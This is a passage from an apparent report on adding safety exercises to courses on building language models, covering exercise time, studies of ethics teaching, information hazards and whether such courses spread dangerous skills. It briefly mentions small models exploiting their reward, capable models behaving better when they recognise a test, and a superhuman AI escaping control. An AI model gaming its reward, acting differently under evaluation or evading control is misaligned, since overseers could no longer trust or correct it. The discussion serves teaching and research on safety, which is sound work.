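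### Hours, and what would have to go

The times below are rough estimates of a prepared student's working time. They don't include training runs that the student can leave unattended, and they assume the teacher supplies the data and some starter code.

| Stage | Exercise | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check a toxicity filter's mistakes | 1.5 |
| Evaluation | Test whether refusals hide knowledge | 2 |
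| Preference training | Reverse the labels in a small data set | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on maths | Measure refusals before and after | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Observe a reward being exploited | 1.5 |
| Finished model | Probe the internals | 2 |
| **Total** | | **9** |

CS336 is a five-unit course, and each unit at Stanford means about three hours of work a week, so the ten-week course takes roughly 150 hours. The nine hours of safety exercises would be 6% of that. The 19 class sessions take 25 hours, which leaves about 25 hours for each of the five assignments. The safety exercises would add about a third of an assignment, or slightly less because students already do much of the filtering exercise. If debugging doubled the time, as it easily could, they would add about two thirds of an assignment.

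The teacher would have to cut existing material to make room for the safety exercises. Stanford's 2026 schedule has two lectures on scaling laws, two on parallelism (splitting the work of training across many processors) and one on multimodality. If the teacher wanted a lecture to introduce the exercises, the one on multimodality would be the easiest to drop, because none of the five assignments depends on it. To give students time for the exercises, the teacher could shorten the second assignment, in which they speed up attention and spread training across several processors.

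That would be a loss, because many students probably take CS336 to learn these skills, and people who do safety research on large models need them too. Still, losing a third of one assignment wouldn't turn CS336 into a different course. The objection that a building course has no room for safety material applies much more to a full week of lectures than to exercises like these, most of which reuse code and models the students already have.

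A shorter course has less material to cut to make room for safety exercises, and nine hours would be a lot to add to a weekend with nanochat or to Raschka's seven chapters. An author who wanted only one exercise could choose the one with reversed labels, which takes minutes of training on a free processor and shows most clearly that the data determine what preference training does.

### What these exercises leave out

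The small models in these exercises lack the abilities that worry people most. For example, they are unlikely to recognize that they are being tested and behave better because of it. Students can watch a small model exploit its reward, but they can only imagine a far more capable system doing the same. The exercises could even reassure students too much. A student who has seen a probe pick out harmful requests in a small model might assume that the same tool would detect when a capable model has aims of its own.

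They also put the learner in the position of a careful developer whose model nobody else can use or change, whereas misuse usually involves other people. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, even if it did well on SimpleSafetyTests. Students could practise deciding whether to publish weights. After measuring their own model's refusals, they could write an argument for or against releasing a much more capable model with the same results, and say who should be able to veto the release.

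Governance is harder to turn into a coding exercise. No exercise in the table deals with what the law should require of developers, who should inspect their models, or how companies should behave when racing each other. A short reading could at least introduce these subjects. Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.2*, written for beginners, covers scams and disinformation, and explains that the cost of training large models could concentrate power in a few organisations. It describes lawyers who faced sanctions after a language model invented a court case for them. It also presents the argument that a superhuman AI could escape human control, and notes that some experts dismiss this as science fiction.

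A student could finish that reading in under half an hour, and it would fill some of the largest gaps in the exercises. But it is only an introduction, and Oregon State University strongly recommends that its students take a separate course on AI ethics afterwards.

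## Does safety or ethics teaching in technical courses change learners?

Nine hours of safety exercises are worth adding to a model-building course only if they change learners in some way that matters. Knowledge is the easiest change to show, since a teacher can ask students what prompt injection is before and after a lesson. Measuring attitudes and confidence requires a questionnaire, and students can often guess which answers their teacher hopes for. Finding out whether students make different choices in later technical work requires examining that work, preferably without telling the students what to look out for. Effects on careers are the hardest to show, because they take years to appear and many other things influence careers.

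Most of the evidence is about attitudes and confidence, and nearly all of it comes from ethics teaching in general computing courses rather than safety exercises in courses on building language models. There is fairly good evidence that a few hours of teaching can raise students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues. No published study appears to have tested whether learners build safer systems afterwards.

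### What students know

The best evidence on safety knowledge comes from an introductory problem-solving course at Virginia Tech, where students used language models in their ordinary coursework. *Thinking Before Prompting* (Nizamani, Donekal Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) describes the material on risk that teachers added in several weeks of the course. Students learned about privacy and the limits of built-in safeguards, made a chatbot that imitated a famous computing figure, read about lawsuits over chatbots and children, and later studied how models can write insecure code.

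At the start and end of the semester, 244 students wrote down the security concerns they associated with language models. By the end, fewer said they didn't know, and more mentioned leaks of personal data. Some mentioned hallucination and prompt injection, which nobody had at the start.

The study had no comparison group, so some students may have picked up these terms from the news or from using the models for a semester. General ethical worries became less common, but that could partly be because the researchers recorded at most two concerns per answer, which left no room for a general worry if a student listed two specific risks. The researchers didn't test whether students remembered any of this later or used the models more carefully.

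### Interest and confidence

Harvard began one of the best-known programmes of embedded ethics teaching in 2017, after its founders noticed that even students who cared about ethics quickly lost sight of it when busy with a technical design task. A philosopher joins a computer science course for one or two classes, leads a discussion of an ethical problem related to the course and sets an assignment. In the machine learning course, for example, students designed a fair hiring algorithm and defended their choices.

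*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz et al., 2019) reports on a pilot in 14 courses over three semesters. Students filled in a short survey after each session. In every course, more than 80% found the session interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses.

Students liked the sessions, but the survey can't show that the sessions changed them, because nobody asked the same questions beforehand or asked students who had no session. Grosz and colleagues wanted to measure effects over several years. They thought each intervention was too small for a before-and-after survey in a single course to be useful.

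They may have been too pessimistic about that. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto have since published three evaluations, which they summarise in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*. The first, from 2022, tested two ethics modules on COVID-19 contact tracing in a second-level programming course. Students had to argue for the interests of an assigned party, such as health professionals or people who cared most about privacy.

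According to Somerset's notes on the paper, 217 students took the course with the modules and 624 took a different course without them. Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in handling them, for a maximum score of 42. The average rose from 28.14 to 32.39 with the modules and from 27.87 to 28.21 without them. The students with the modules therefore gained 3.91 points more, or about two thirds of a point per question. This difference is a bit more than half a standard deviation, a respectable effect for two modules. These students seem easier to influence than the experts in Field's survey, whose concern hardly changed after a short reading.

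The students were not randomly assigned, and the comparison group had more women and more students whose parents hadn't been to university. But the two groups started with almost the same scores, which makes it less likely that these differences explain the result. The students also rated themselves, which is a bigger problem. Someone who has just had two ethics modules may feel more able to deal with an ethical issue without being any better at noticing one.

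The second Toronto study, from 2023, examined how long the gains lasted and whether more modules added to them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. A first module again raised students' confidence, but several modules in the same semester didn't raise it further. Scores fell between semesters, and another module in a later semester brought them back up.

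The founders of Harvard's program expected repeated modules to have "a compounding effect". In the Toronto results, repeated modules seem instead to restore gains that had faded. If safety teaching works the same way, one exercise in a building course might raise confidence about as much as six would. Several exercises may still be worthwhile, because practical skills such as red-teaming probably improve with practice, and the Toronto questionnaire didn't measure skills.

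*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) also reports positive results, from a programme at Northeastern University that adds modules on analysing values to computer science courses. But the researchers warn that the popularity of embedded ethics "has outpaced the evidence of its positive outcomes". Some of that evidence is very limited. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025), which describes a machine learning course with ethical content, bases its evaluation on a survey of 12 students.

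### The Shibaura course

A course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo is closer to this report's subject than the courses above, because it taught how generative models work and then how they fail. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes the 2024 version, a graduate elective that also admitted exchange students and had seven weekly sessions of three and a half hours.

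The first two weeks covered machine learning and basic generative models. In the third, a guest speaker explained how to build a transformer from scratch, with no coding by students, and the class then covered the basics of alignment in the safety sense. Later sessions covered corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it), interpretability, evaluation and governance. For the final project, worth half the marks, each group chose a topic and planned how to test for its risks and reduce them. Groups were marked on their plan and presentation, not on programming.

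Thirty-five students enrolled and 19 answered the survey at the end. Of these, 11 said they had sufficiently achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety and five said they had somewhat achieved it, a total of 84%. One was neutral and two said they hadn't achieved it at all. The figure for the whole class could be from 46% to 91%, depending on what the 16 students who didn't reply would have said.

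Tan and colleagues think the results suggest that teaching capabilities first and safety second was effective. The survey can't show this, because every student was taught in the same order. To test whether the order mattered, the teachers would have had to teach some students safety first, or both subjects together throughout, and compare the results. The students may have learned just as much from the group discussions or guest speakers in any order, and some may already have known the material.

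Another reason to doubt that the 84% reflects the safety teaching in particular is that students may just have been reporting that they liked the course. The same number, 16 of the 19, said they had at least somewhat achieved the goals for machine learning fundamentals and for knowledge of applications, and 16 were satisfied with the course overall. ARENA, a training programme for people entering safety research, asks participants to rate themselves before and after, which is better than asking once but still relies on their own judgement.

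Tan and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the survey may over-represent satisfied students and can't establish what caused any gains. They plan to add tests before and after the course and mark the reports against a fixed standard. One group's project became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, so at least one group could do serious work, though it may have been strong before the course.

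Some students wanted to write code, and others thought there were too many guest lectures. Tan and colleagues now plan to add five- to eight-minute class demonstrations in which the instructor makes a model fail. Students in a course on building language models could do this themselves with a model they had trained.

Before designing the course, Tan and colleagues reviewed courses at other universities and organisations and rated how much structured practice each gave in technical safety work, such as red-teaming or replicating a safety paper.

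| Course or programme | Main subject | Technical safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 | Technical safety | Yes |
| Princeton COS597Q | Technical alignment | Limited |
| UC Berkeley's student-led introduction | Introduction to AI safety | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783 | Trustworthy machine learning | Yes |
| MIT Ethics for Engineers | Ethics and governance | Limited |
| BlueDot Impact, a non-profit | Alignment and governance | Partial |
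| University of Tokyo, AI and Social Justice | Ethics and social justice | Limited |
| University of Tsukuba, Human-Centered AI | Human-centred AI | Limited or varies |
| Tokyo and Kyoto workshops | Governance and philosophy | Limited |

They conclude that Japan has relatively few courses that connect capabilities to safety testing. That may be true, but the scan is only illustrative, and it mostly compares safety courses abroad with ethics courses in Japan. The ratings are also rough. Princeton's course is rated "limited", even though the text describes coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers. None of the nine entries is a model-building course with safety material added, so the scan doesn't show how well that combination works.

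### What people build, and where they work

In at least one randomised trial, researchers scored what programmers built instead of asking how they felt. The trial, reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), involved about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them students in a university bootcamp. Everyone had to write an algorithm that predicted people's maths scores from biographical details, then apply it to 20,000 new people. The bootcamp students did this as graded homework.

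The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first got training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, and the second got representative data. The third got the unrepresentative data with a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the same data and reminder as the third, plus a short, plain-language guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

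Better data reduced bias the most. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. For example, suppose engineers' predictions for one group of people are 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average squared error is 10² + 15² = 325. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and cuts the standard deviation to 10, the error falls to 200, but the predictions for that group are still 10 points too low on average.

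Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, though they may have been better programmers anyway. Most engineers didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. This is a reason for a course on building language models to have students practise a safety method and get feedback on it, rather than just give them a description of it.

Cowgill and colleagues measured how a reminder or a guide affected work on the assignment it came with. They didn't teach a course or check whether participants' later algorithms were less biased. Their trial also covered only biased predictions, not models that help with crimes or pursue unintended aims. It is still the closest thing to a test of whether teaching makes people build safer systems. Dougherty writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has tested whether ethics teaching in theory courses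 carries over to students' later technical courses.

A few studies have asked students about later work. The third Toronto study, from 2024, covered students on work placements in industry or research. Horton told the University of Toronto that students who had taken modules in only one or two courses were "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work". The paper's more cautious conclusion is that modules can have this kind of effect but that the questions need further study.

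Ghosh and Coppola (2025), in *Empowering Engineering Graduates to Contribute towards Designing Safer Generative AI Tools*, interviewed 12 of the 36 students who had taken a ten-week course on the ethics of generative AI at the University of Washington. Nine said they had changed how they used AI tools. One, who had been an intern at a startup, said she had influenced many of its decisions about using AI. But Ghosh taught the course and did the interviews, so this is partly a teacher's view of his own teaching, like Barak's observations of his Harvard course. Students who disliked the course also had little reason to volunteer for an interview.

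Evidence on careers is less encouraging. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from accredited institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. Most cared more about pay, location and workplace culture than about ethical issues. Many who had applied to a company whose activities conflicted with their stated concerns said that they needed the money, in one case to avoid becoming homeless, or that ethical employers were impossible to find.

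Abdalla and colleagues had no comparison group, so their results don't show that ethics teaching failed. The students might have cared even less without the teaching. A person's choice of employer is also a poor measure of how safely they build things, since someone who joins an AI company for the salary may still insist on testing its model properly.

### Does a little teaching give false assurance?

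Some teachers worry that a small amount of safety teaching makes students think they can handle problems they can't. The Toronto studies found that students became more confident after a couple of modules, but they didn't test ability, so we can't tell whether confidence rose by more than ability.

A study at Princeton suggests the opposite. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 students who had taken a semester-long technology ethics course with 315 similar students who hadn't. Each student imagined developing four products, such as facial recognition software. Two of the product descriptions spelled out ethical concerns, and the other two mentioned none.

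Students from the course saw more of a moral issue in the products, averaging 5.77 on a seven-point scale against 5.20 for the others. They showed little sign of false assurance: they were no more confident in their decisions, thought the long-term consequences were less predictable, and were more inclined to look for further information before deciding.

Foster-Hanson and colleagues expected the course to help most when the description didn't mention any ethical concerns, but they found no sign of this. They therefore couldn't show that the course made students better at anticipating harms that nobody had pointed out, which is what a developer most needs to do. The students had also chosen to take the course, and the researchers dropped a planned before-and-after comparison because only 33 students completed both surveys. The course lasted a whole semester, so the study doesn't rule out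 that a single lecture would have a worse effect.

The Virginia Tech answers offer a small hint that such teaching might change learners. One student's first answer was about companies storing and selling users' data. After the course, the student wrote that language models learn from chats and store them in a cache until somebody deletes it. The first answer was vaguer but closer to the truth, because the second confuses the model with the service around it, which may well store a user's chats. A learner who had built a model would be less likely to make this mistake.

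One student's answer can't show whether the teaching gives students false assurance, and none of these studies compared how well students expected to do with how well they did. That comparison is worth making, but the evidence of false assurance is too weak to justify leaving safety out of a course.

### A trial that would answer the question

Researchers could run a trial within an existing course on building language models. All the students would have the same main lectures and assignments, but they would be randomly divided into three equal groups for nine hours of additional work. The first group would do the safety exercises described in the previous section. The second would do extra capability exercises, so that both groups got equal practice in working with models. The third would have a single lecture on safety and spend the rest of the nine hours on capability exercises. Including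 this third group would allow researchers to test the claim about false assurance.

Students who missed the safety exercises could do them after the trial. An American project listed by Grantome, a database of research grants, took a similar approach with beginning programmers, giving one group ethics lessons early in the course and a control group the lessons later. The investigators also planned to measure technical learning. This trial should do the same, in case the safety exercises make students worse at building models.

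About six months later, in another required course, the students would get an open-ended project, such as training a small chatbot for a public library and getting it ready for visitors. The instructions wouldn't mention safety. Markers who didn't know which group a student had been in would check whether the student had tested the chatbot for harmful behaviour. They would also run their own hidden tests, with harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and ordinary questions about books. The last two kinds would show whether the chatbot refused too much.

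Before seeing the results, each student would predict how many of 100 harmful requests their chatbot would answer. Suppose the chatbots from both the single-lecture group and the group with no safety teaching answered 30 on average, but students had predicted 5 in the first group and 25 in the second. The lecture would have made students more confident without making their chatbots safer.

The trial would need about 80 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 20% of students with no safety teaching tested for harmful behaviour on their own initiative and the exercises raised this to 40%. If 30% of students dropped out before the later project, each group would need about 115 at the start. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 20% to 30%, would take about 290 per group even without dropouts. Few courses on building language models are that large, so several universities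 might have to run the trial together or repeat it over several years.

Students in the safety group could also easily share an exercise with friends in another group. Cowgill and colleagues had to adapt their trial to deal with this. Researchers could assign whole discussion sections to a group instead of individuals, but students in the same section tend to resemble each other, so this might double the number of students needed. An online course would have less sharing between groups and far more learners, though many would never finish.

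It would also be worth telling a random half of the students, in the project instructions, that the chatbot must be safe for the public. If the safety exercises improved the chatbots of only those students, the exercises would have taught a skill that people use only when asked. An employer could ask for it, but someone training a model alone at home has nobody to ask them, so for that person the exercises would also have to make using the skill a habit.

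## Do these courses spread dangerous capability?

Adding safety exercises to a course on building language models makes sense only if the course should exist. Some people who worry about AI doubt that it should. They think teaching thousands of strangers to train these models spreads a dangerous skill, and that nine hours of safety exercises wouldn't make up for that.

### Information hazards

The usual term for this worry is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The most obvious kind is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but a general idea can also be hazardous. Someone with the right training and resources may be able to work out how to build a fission bomb after learning only that fission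 could power one.

Drawing attention to promising ways to do harm can help people with bad intentions even when the information is already public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, so these people have to search for one that works, and anyone who singles out the promising ones shortens the search. The teachers of a good building course do something similar for their learners. They pick a few dozen methods that work out of thousands of papers, put them in a sensible order and supply tests that show when the code is right. Teachers tend to defend a course by pointing out that nothing in it is secret, but this defence is weaker than it sounds because the selection itself helps.

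Bostrom catalogues these harms but doesn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, which he notes any policymaker would have to do. He also warns that clumsy censorship can backfire. *Spycatcher*, which he calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Some alignment researchers are much stricter about what should be published. They note that people trying to build superintelligence of any kind outnumber and outspend those trying to build a safe one, who also have the harder problem. They conclude that an insight both groups can use will mostly help the wrong group. They would therefore publish an idea only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and they think almost nothing meets that test. In their view, researchers should share other ideas privately with people they trust, or keep them to themselves.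 They reject the usual excuses that an idea is already public or that one person's contribution is small, because a public idea can still become better known and small contributions add up.

The difference in numbers proves less than it seems to. Suppose that, at the current pace, capability researchers need 10 more years to build superintelligence and safety researchers need 12 to learn how to control it. A tool that makes everyone 10% faster cuts these to about 9.1 and 10.9 years. Superintelligence still comes first, but the gap is slightly shorter. People lose calendar time for things the tool can't speed up, such as passing laws. To show that sharing the tool makes things worse, the hard-liners need to show that this lost time matters a lot, or that the tool speeds up safety work by a smaller percentage than capability work. They argue for the second, saying that alignment depends more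 on long chains of thought that have to happen in order.

Bostrom's idea and the harder line are mainly about research, so they don't automatically apply to introductory teaching. Engineers at an AI company can gain something from a new result, but not from a lecture on attention, because they already use attention every day. Some hard-liners still extend their view to teaching, and would rather that people learning the basics of deep learning didn't post their notes in public. But if an introductory course does harm, it must be through the people who take it. Learners might misuse a model, speed up the work of frontier companies after they graduate, or pick up a culture in which building comes first and safety comes later, if at all.

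### Misuse by a learner

A learner is very unlikely to build a dangerous model from scratch, because of the cost. Training nanochat takes about four hours on eight top-end processors. At around $6 per processor per hour, a typical price among the cloud providers that Stanford lists, that comes to about $192. A frontier training run costs over $100 million, or about 500,000 times as much. A learner who put $20,000 of savings into a single run would have about 1/5,000 of the money needed.

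This protection will weaken with time. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell threefold every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $192 in about 12 years. If it fell tenfold every year, that would take less than six years. Today's frontier models would be just as capable then as they are now, even though newer models would have surpassed them.

The bigger problem with the comparison is that people can misuse a model without training one from scratch. Several companies publish the weights of capable models, and adapting one of these costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. The skill that matters for misuse is therefore adapting an existing model.

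A course on building language models does teach students how to adapt a model, in its material on post-training. But someone who only wants to adapt a model doesn't need to write a tokenizer, speed up attention or fit a scaling curve, which take up most of a course like CS336. Short tutorials teach fine-tuning without any of that. Many people with bad intentions won't train a model. A fraudster who wants a convincing letter can ask an ordinary chatbot for one, or download a model that someone else has already altered.

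AI also makes the course less necessary for criminals. The introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview from The Cognitive Revolution, describes AI coding agents as starting to lower the engineering barrier in AI research. They presumably lower it for criminals too, which raises the overall risk of misuse but means that a course on building models adds less to it.

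The number of people who could misuse a model only because they took a course is the number of learners, times the share who have bad intentions, times the share of those who couldn't have managed without the course. Suppose that 100,000 people take a course online, that one in 10,000 wants to do serious harm, and that nine out of ten of those could have learned the same things elsewhere. The course then produces one extra person who is willing and able to misuse a model. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

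The size of the worst possible harm matters more here than the number of learners, because one extra fraudster would hardly add to the many who already exist, while one extra person could kill thousands. But a person planning an attack on that scale would also need materials and practical skills that no course on language models provides.

### Graduates who work on frontier models

Graduates who mean well can also cause harm. Someone who learns to train models efficiently at Stanford and then does excellent work at an AI company may speed up the development of dangerous systems. Programmes that train safety researchers have had to consider this risk, because they teach many of the same skills.

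ARENA chooses its participants partly on how likely they are to work on safety instead of general AI development, "despite teaching skills applicable to both". It advertises mostly where people already know about AI safety, such as specialist job boards and chat channels. About 370 people applied for 30 places on the course in London in January and February 2026. The staff set a coding test and interviewed candidates. Of the 29 who took part, seven were software engineers, seven were doing or had recently finished a doctorate, and only three already worked as safety researchers.

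Participants spent a week each on neural networks, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning (including RLHF), and evaluation, then a fifth week on a project. They rated their own skills out of ten before and after, and estimated how long it would have taken them to learn each week's material alone.

| Week's subject | Rating before | Rating after | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
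| Neural networks | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluation | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 |

By these estimates, ARENA's participants learned in four weeks what would otherwise have taken them more than nine. This suggests that when the material is already public, teaching saves a capable and motivated person about five weeks. That is useful, but much less significant than giving them an ability they couldn't have gained otherwise. The estimates come from people who had just enjoyed the course, and less determined learners might never have finished alone.

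Most of these skills would also be useful to an AI company. ARENA relies on its participants to use them for safety, and their plans suggest that they will. On the last day, four were already in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, and 24 or 25 others were applying for jobs in the field or planning to (ARENA's report gives 24 in its summary and 25 in its main text). Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of ten. But these plans may not lead to jobs, and ARENA had chosen these people because they seemed likely to have such plans.

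ARENA selects its in-person participants, but anyone can use its material. In 2026 it moved everything to a new website intended partly for people studying alone. It plans to add exercises on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method used in CS336's maths assignment.

Redwood Research was more guarded with its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which it first ran in January 2022. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* invited applications for about 20 places, and 28 people took part. When Redwood announced a second round that year, it wrote that selection would "strongly favour" people who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Two people who read the announcement asked for the material to study alone, and one then reported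 that it wasn't public.

The announcement gives no reason for keeping the material private. Redwood Research may have worried about spreading the skills, or it may not have wanted to tidy up the code for outsiders. Redwood later let people request access. By then, keeping the material private would have achieved little, because ARENA had based its own curriculum partly on MLAB's.

MATS, which pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors, has published the most about where its alumni go. In 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who answered in time, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

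That 1.4% is one person. MATS originally published 7%, then corrected it because the count included two people who hadn't finished the programme during the study period and two who answered late. Counting the two late answers would make the figure three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS thinks this would mislead in the other direction, because MATS left out other late answers too.

Only 46% of the alumni responded, so about 85 people didn't. Someone who worked on making models more powerful might well have been reluctant to tell a safety programme about it. If one in ten of those who didn't respond did such work, the share for all alumni would be about 6%.

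The categories also overlap. MATS reports that of the three people who chose "capabilities," two said they worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two also mentioned alignment. The third described working on startups meant to improve AI safety. And someone who improves preference training at an AI company might call the work alignment, though it also makes the company's product more capable.

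MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, but the published analysis gives no figure for capability work. According to the analysis, the more engaged and successful alumni were also more likely to respond. Its breakdown by year group counts about 95% of people as working at an AI safety organisation and about 81% as working at a frontier laboratory. Most people must therefore be in both groups, and the figures don't show what work they do. MATS also advertises that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, but this doesn't show what the other 20% do.

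The evidence suggests that few MATS alumni work on capabilities, though probably more than one in seventy. We can learn very little from it about people who take an ordinary course on building language models. MATS and ARENA recruit people who already care about safety, pay their costs and surround them with safety researchers. CS336 does none of this, and anyone can watch its lectures on YouTube.

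### How many safety researchers would make up for it?

MATS replied in 2023 to the charge that it helps capabilities research. Most of its participants were graduate students in technical subjects, and it believed they would have gone into AI anyway. It also deliberately made itself less attractive than an industry internship by paying less and asking applicants difficult questions about AI safety. It estimated that adding one typical MATS graduate to safety research mattered as much as adding five to ten typical capability researchers, because safety has more easy problems left and much capability research is "pointless stuff like image generation".

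The estimate is a guess by people with an interest in the answer, but it helps to show what someone would have to believe to think a programme does more good than harm. If a safety researcher is worth ten capability researchers, more than one in 11 graduates must go into safety, assuming the rest go into capabilities. If the ratio is five, more than one in six must. MATS clears both thresholds easily. A general building course might not, and no published survey appears to show how many of CS336's graduates work on safety. If a safety researcher is worth 100 capability researchers, about one graduate in 100 would be enough.

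This calculation overstates the course's effect by counting every graduate's career as a result of it. People who enrol in CS336 have usually studied machine learning already, and most of them would probably have gone into AI without the course. It affects their skill more than their choice of career.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a graduate who can write a fast version of attention by hand is worth less to them than a few years ago. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, guessed that about half of those who start on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with frontier AI systems in research ability. If that is right, many graduates of building courses won't catch up either, and will do little to speed up frontier AI development. But the courses would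 then also produce fewer useful safety researchers, so their benefits would shrink too.

The opposite could be true for the best graduates. Someone who understands well how models work might now direct dozens of coding agents and get more done than a whole team of engineers could before. Nobody seems to know which effect is larger. On balance, a typical graduate of a model-building course probably speeds up frontier development very slightly. Across tens of thousands of learners that might add up, but most of them will never work at a frontier company.

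### A culture in which building comes first

Bostrom describes a subtler danger, the template hazard. Besides facts, people copy procedures, habits and role models, often without noticing, so a bad role model can do harm without teaching anyone anything false.

CS336 makes refusal training optional and ranks models on its leaderboard only by perplexity, which gives students practice in treating safety as something to do if there is time. A teacher who demonstrated a finished chatbot and then spent five minutes trying to make it misbehave would teach a different habit, even without a lecture on safety.

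Nobody has tested whether a course on building models shapes attitudes in this way. The nearest evidence concerns people who ended up working on safety. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. Most were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% included a programme or organisation that the funder supported among their top four influences, and a quarter named a university group. One person interviewed for the post thought he probably wouldn't have seriously considered a career in AI safety without being around others who planned one.

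The funder asked about its own grants and found some of its respondents through organisations doing this kind of work, so the 60% is probably too high. Still, the people around a student probably affect what the student does later. If a university group can draw people into safety research, a class full of people who admire fast training runs can presumably draw them towards making models faster.

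Even concern for safety doesn't reliably prevent this. The post concedes that efforts to bring people into the field can do harm, for example by empowering people who make things worse, though its author thinks the benefits have been much larger. Some critics blame earlier efforts of this kind for helping to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who counts those companies as a harm should also count the safety research that the same efforts produced, and people who have followed the history closely disagree about whether the overall effect has been good.

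A single course has little influence compared with salaries and employers, as the job-search survey by Abdalla and colleagues suggests. But a teacher, who has no control over what AI companies pay, can easily change what students get credit for in an assignment.

### Would secrecy help?

The most common reply to this objection is that the material is already public. If Stanford took its lectures down, learners would turn to Karpathy's videos or Raschka's book. This is a strong argument against withdrawing any one course, but a weaker defence of all the courses together, since every teacher can point to the others. If none of the courses existed, people would have to piece the subject together from papers, and some would give up.

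If the basics were kept secret, the people who gave up learning them might not be the ones hard-liners worry about. A new employee at a large AI company can learn from colleagues, internal documents and code that outsiders never see. A student in a city with no AI laboratory, who might have become a safety researcher, depends much more on public material. Secrecy would therefore probably hinder safety research more than it hindered the companies.

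Safety researchers need the basics, and ARENA's participants thought the week on transformers and interpretability would have taken them longest to learn alone. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 63% said they had met someone to do research with, and most of those who had published thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. A field that shared its knowledge only among people who already trusted each other would struggle to recruit newcomers.

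The hard-liners are right that slower progress on safety is acceptable if progress on capabilities slows even more, but keeping introductory courses secret is a poor way to achieve that. Thousands of people already know how to train a language model, and frontier companies depend far more on money, processors and unpublished research than on new beginners. Secrecy is much easier to justify for a new and powerful training method, or for detailed instructions for removing a capable model's safeguards.

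### Does safety material answer the objection?

Safety material does very little to prevent deliberate misuse. A person who wants to do harm can finish every exercise in the previous sections and still want to do harm. Some of the lessons might even help them do it. Bostrom points out that the better defenders get at focusing on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. By that reasoning, a session on jailbreaks is riskier than a lecture on tokenizers, and courses on malware have the same problem.

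Teachers can reduce this risk without losing much by using harmless subjects, such as baking or opinions about art, and by having students practise red-teaming on small models that are too weak to help anyone do much harm. None of these exercises requires instructions for removing the safeguards from a powerful model, and it would be hard to justify including such instructions as safety teaching.

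For graduates who join frontier companies, safety material might in principle offset the harm. Suppose 100 graduates all work on capabilities and the course makes each of them 5% more productive. That has about the same effect as adding five capability researchers. If the safety material led just one of the 100 to work on safety instead, and one safety researcher does as much good as five capability researchers do harm, that would roughly cancel the harm. Graduates who stayed in capability work might also test their models more carefully. But no one has shown that nine hours of safety exercises would lead even one student in 100 to switch to safety work.

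Safety material is a much better answer to the worry about culture, because that problem comes from what the course rewards, which the teacher controls. The safety work would have to be required and count towards the grade, since an optional part at the end of the last assignment wouldn't change students' habits.

Adding safety material therefore weakens the objection but doesn't answer it. Selecting learners, as ARENA does, addresses the worry about who acquires the skills more directly, but that is possible only for a course like ARENA's, with 29 people in a London office, and not for a video that anyone can watch. Someone convinced that every additional person who can train a model makes the world more dangerous will still want fewer courses, whatever those courses include.

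## How have security and biology taught skills that can be misused?

Estimates of how many people might misuse a course on building language models are guesses, because nobody has tracked what students do afterward. Computer security and biology have taught risky skills for much longer, so they have some history to examine. In security, a professor proposed teaching students to write viruses, and much of the industry tried to stop him. In biology, universities already taught the risky techniques, and reformers wanted them to also teach about misuse. The biology dispute is closer to the one over language model courses.

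### The Calgary virus course

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course called Computer Viruses and Malware (malware is software written to do harm). Its teacher, the computer scientist John Aycock, planned to have students write viruses. According to *School without thought* (2003), a hostile notice in the antivirus trade publication Virus Bulletin, he thought that professionals who wanted to stop viruses should be able to write one.

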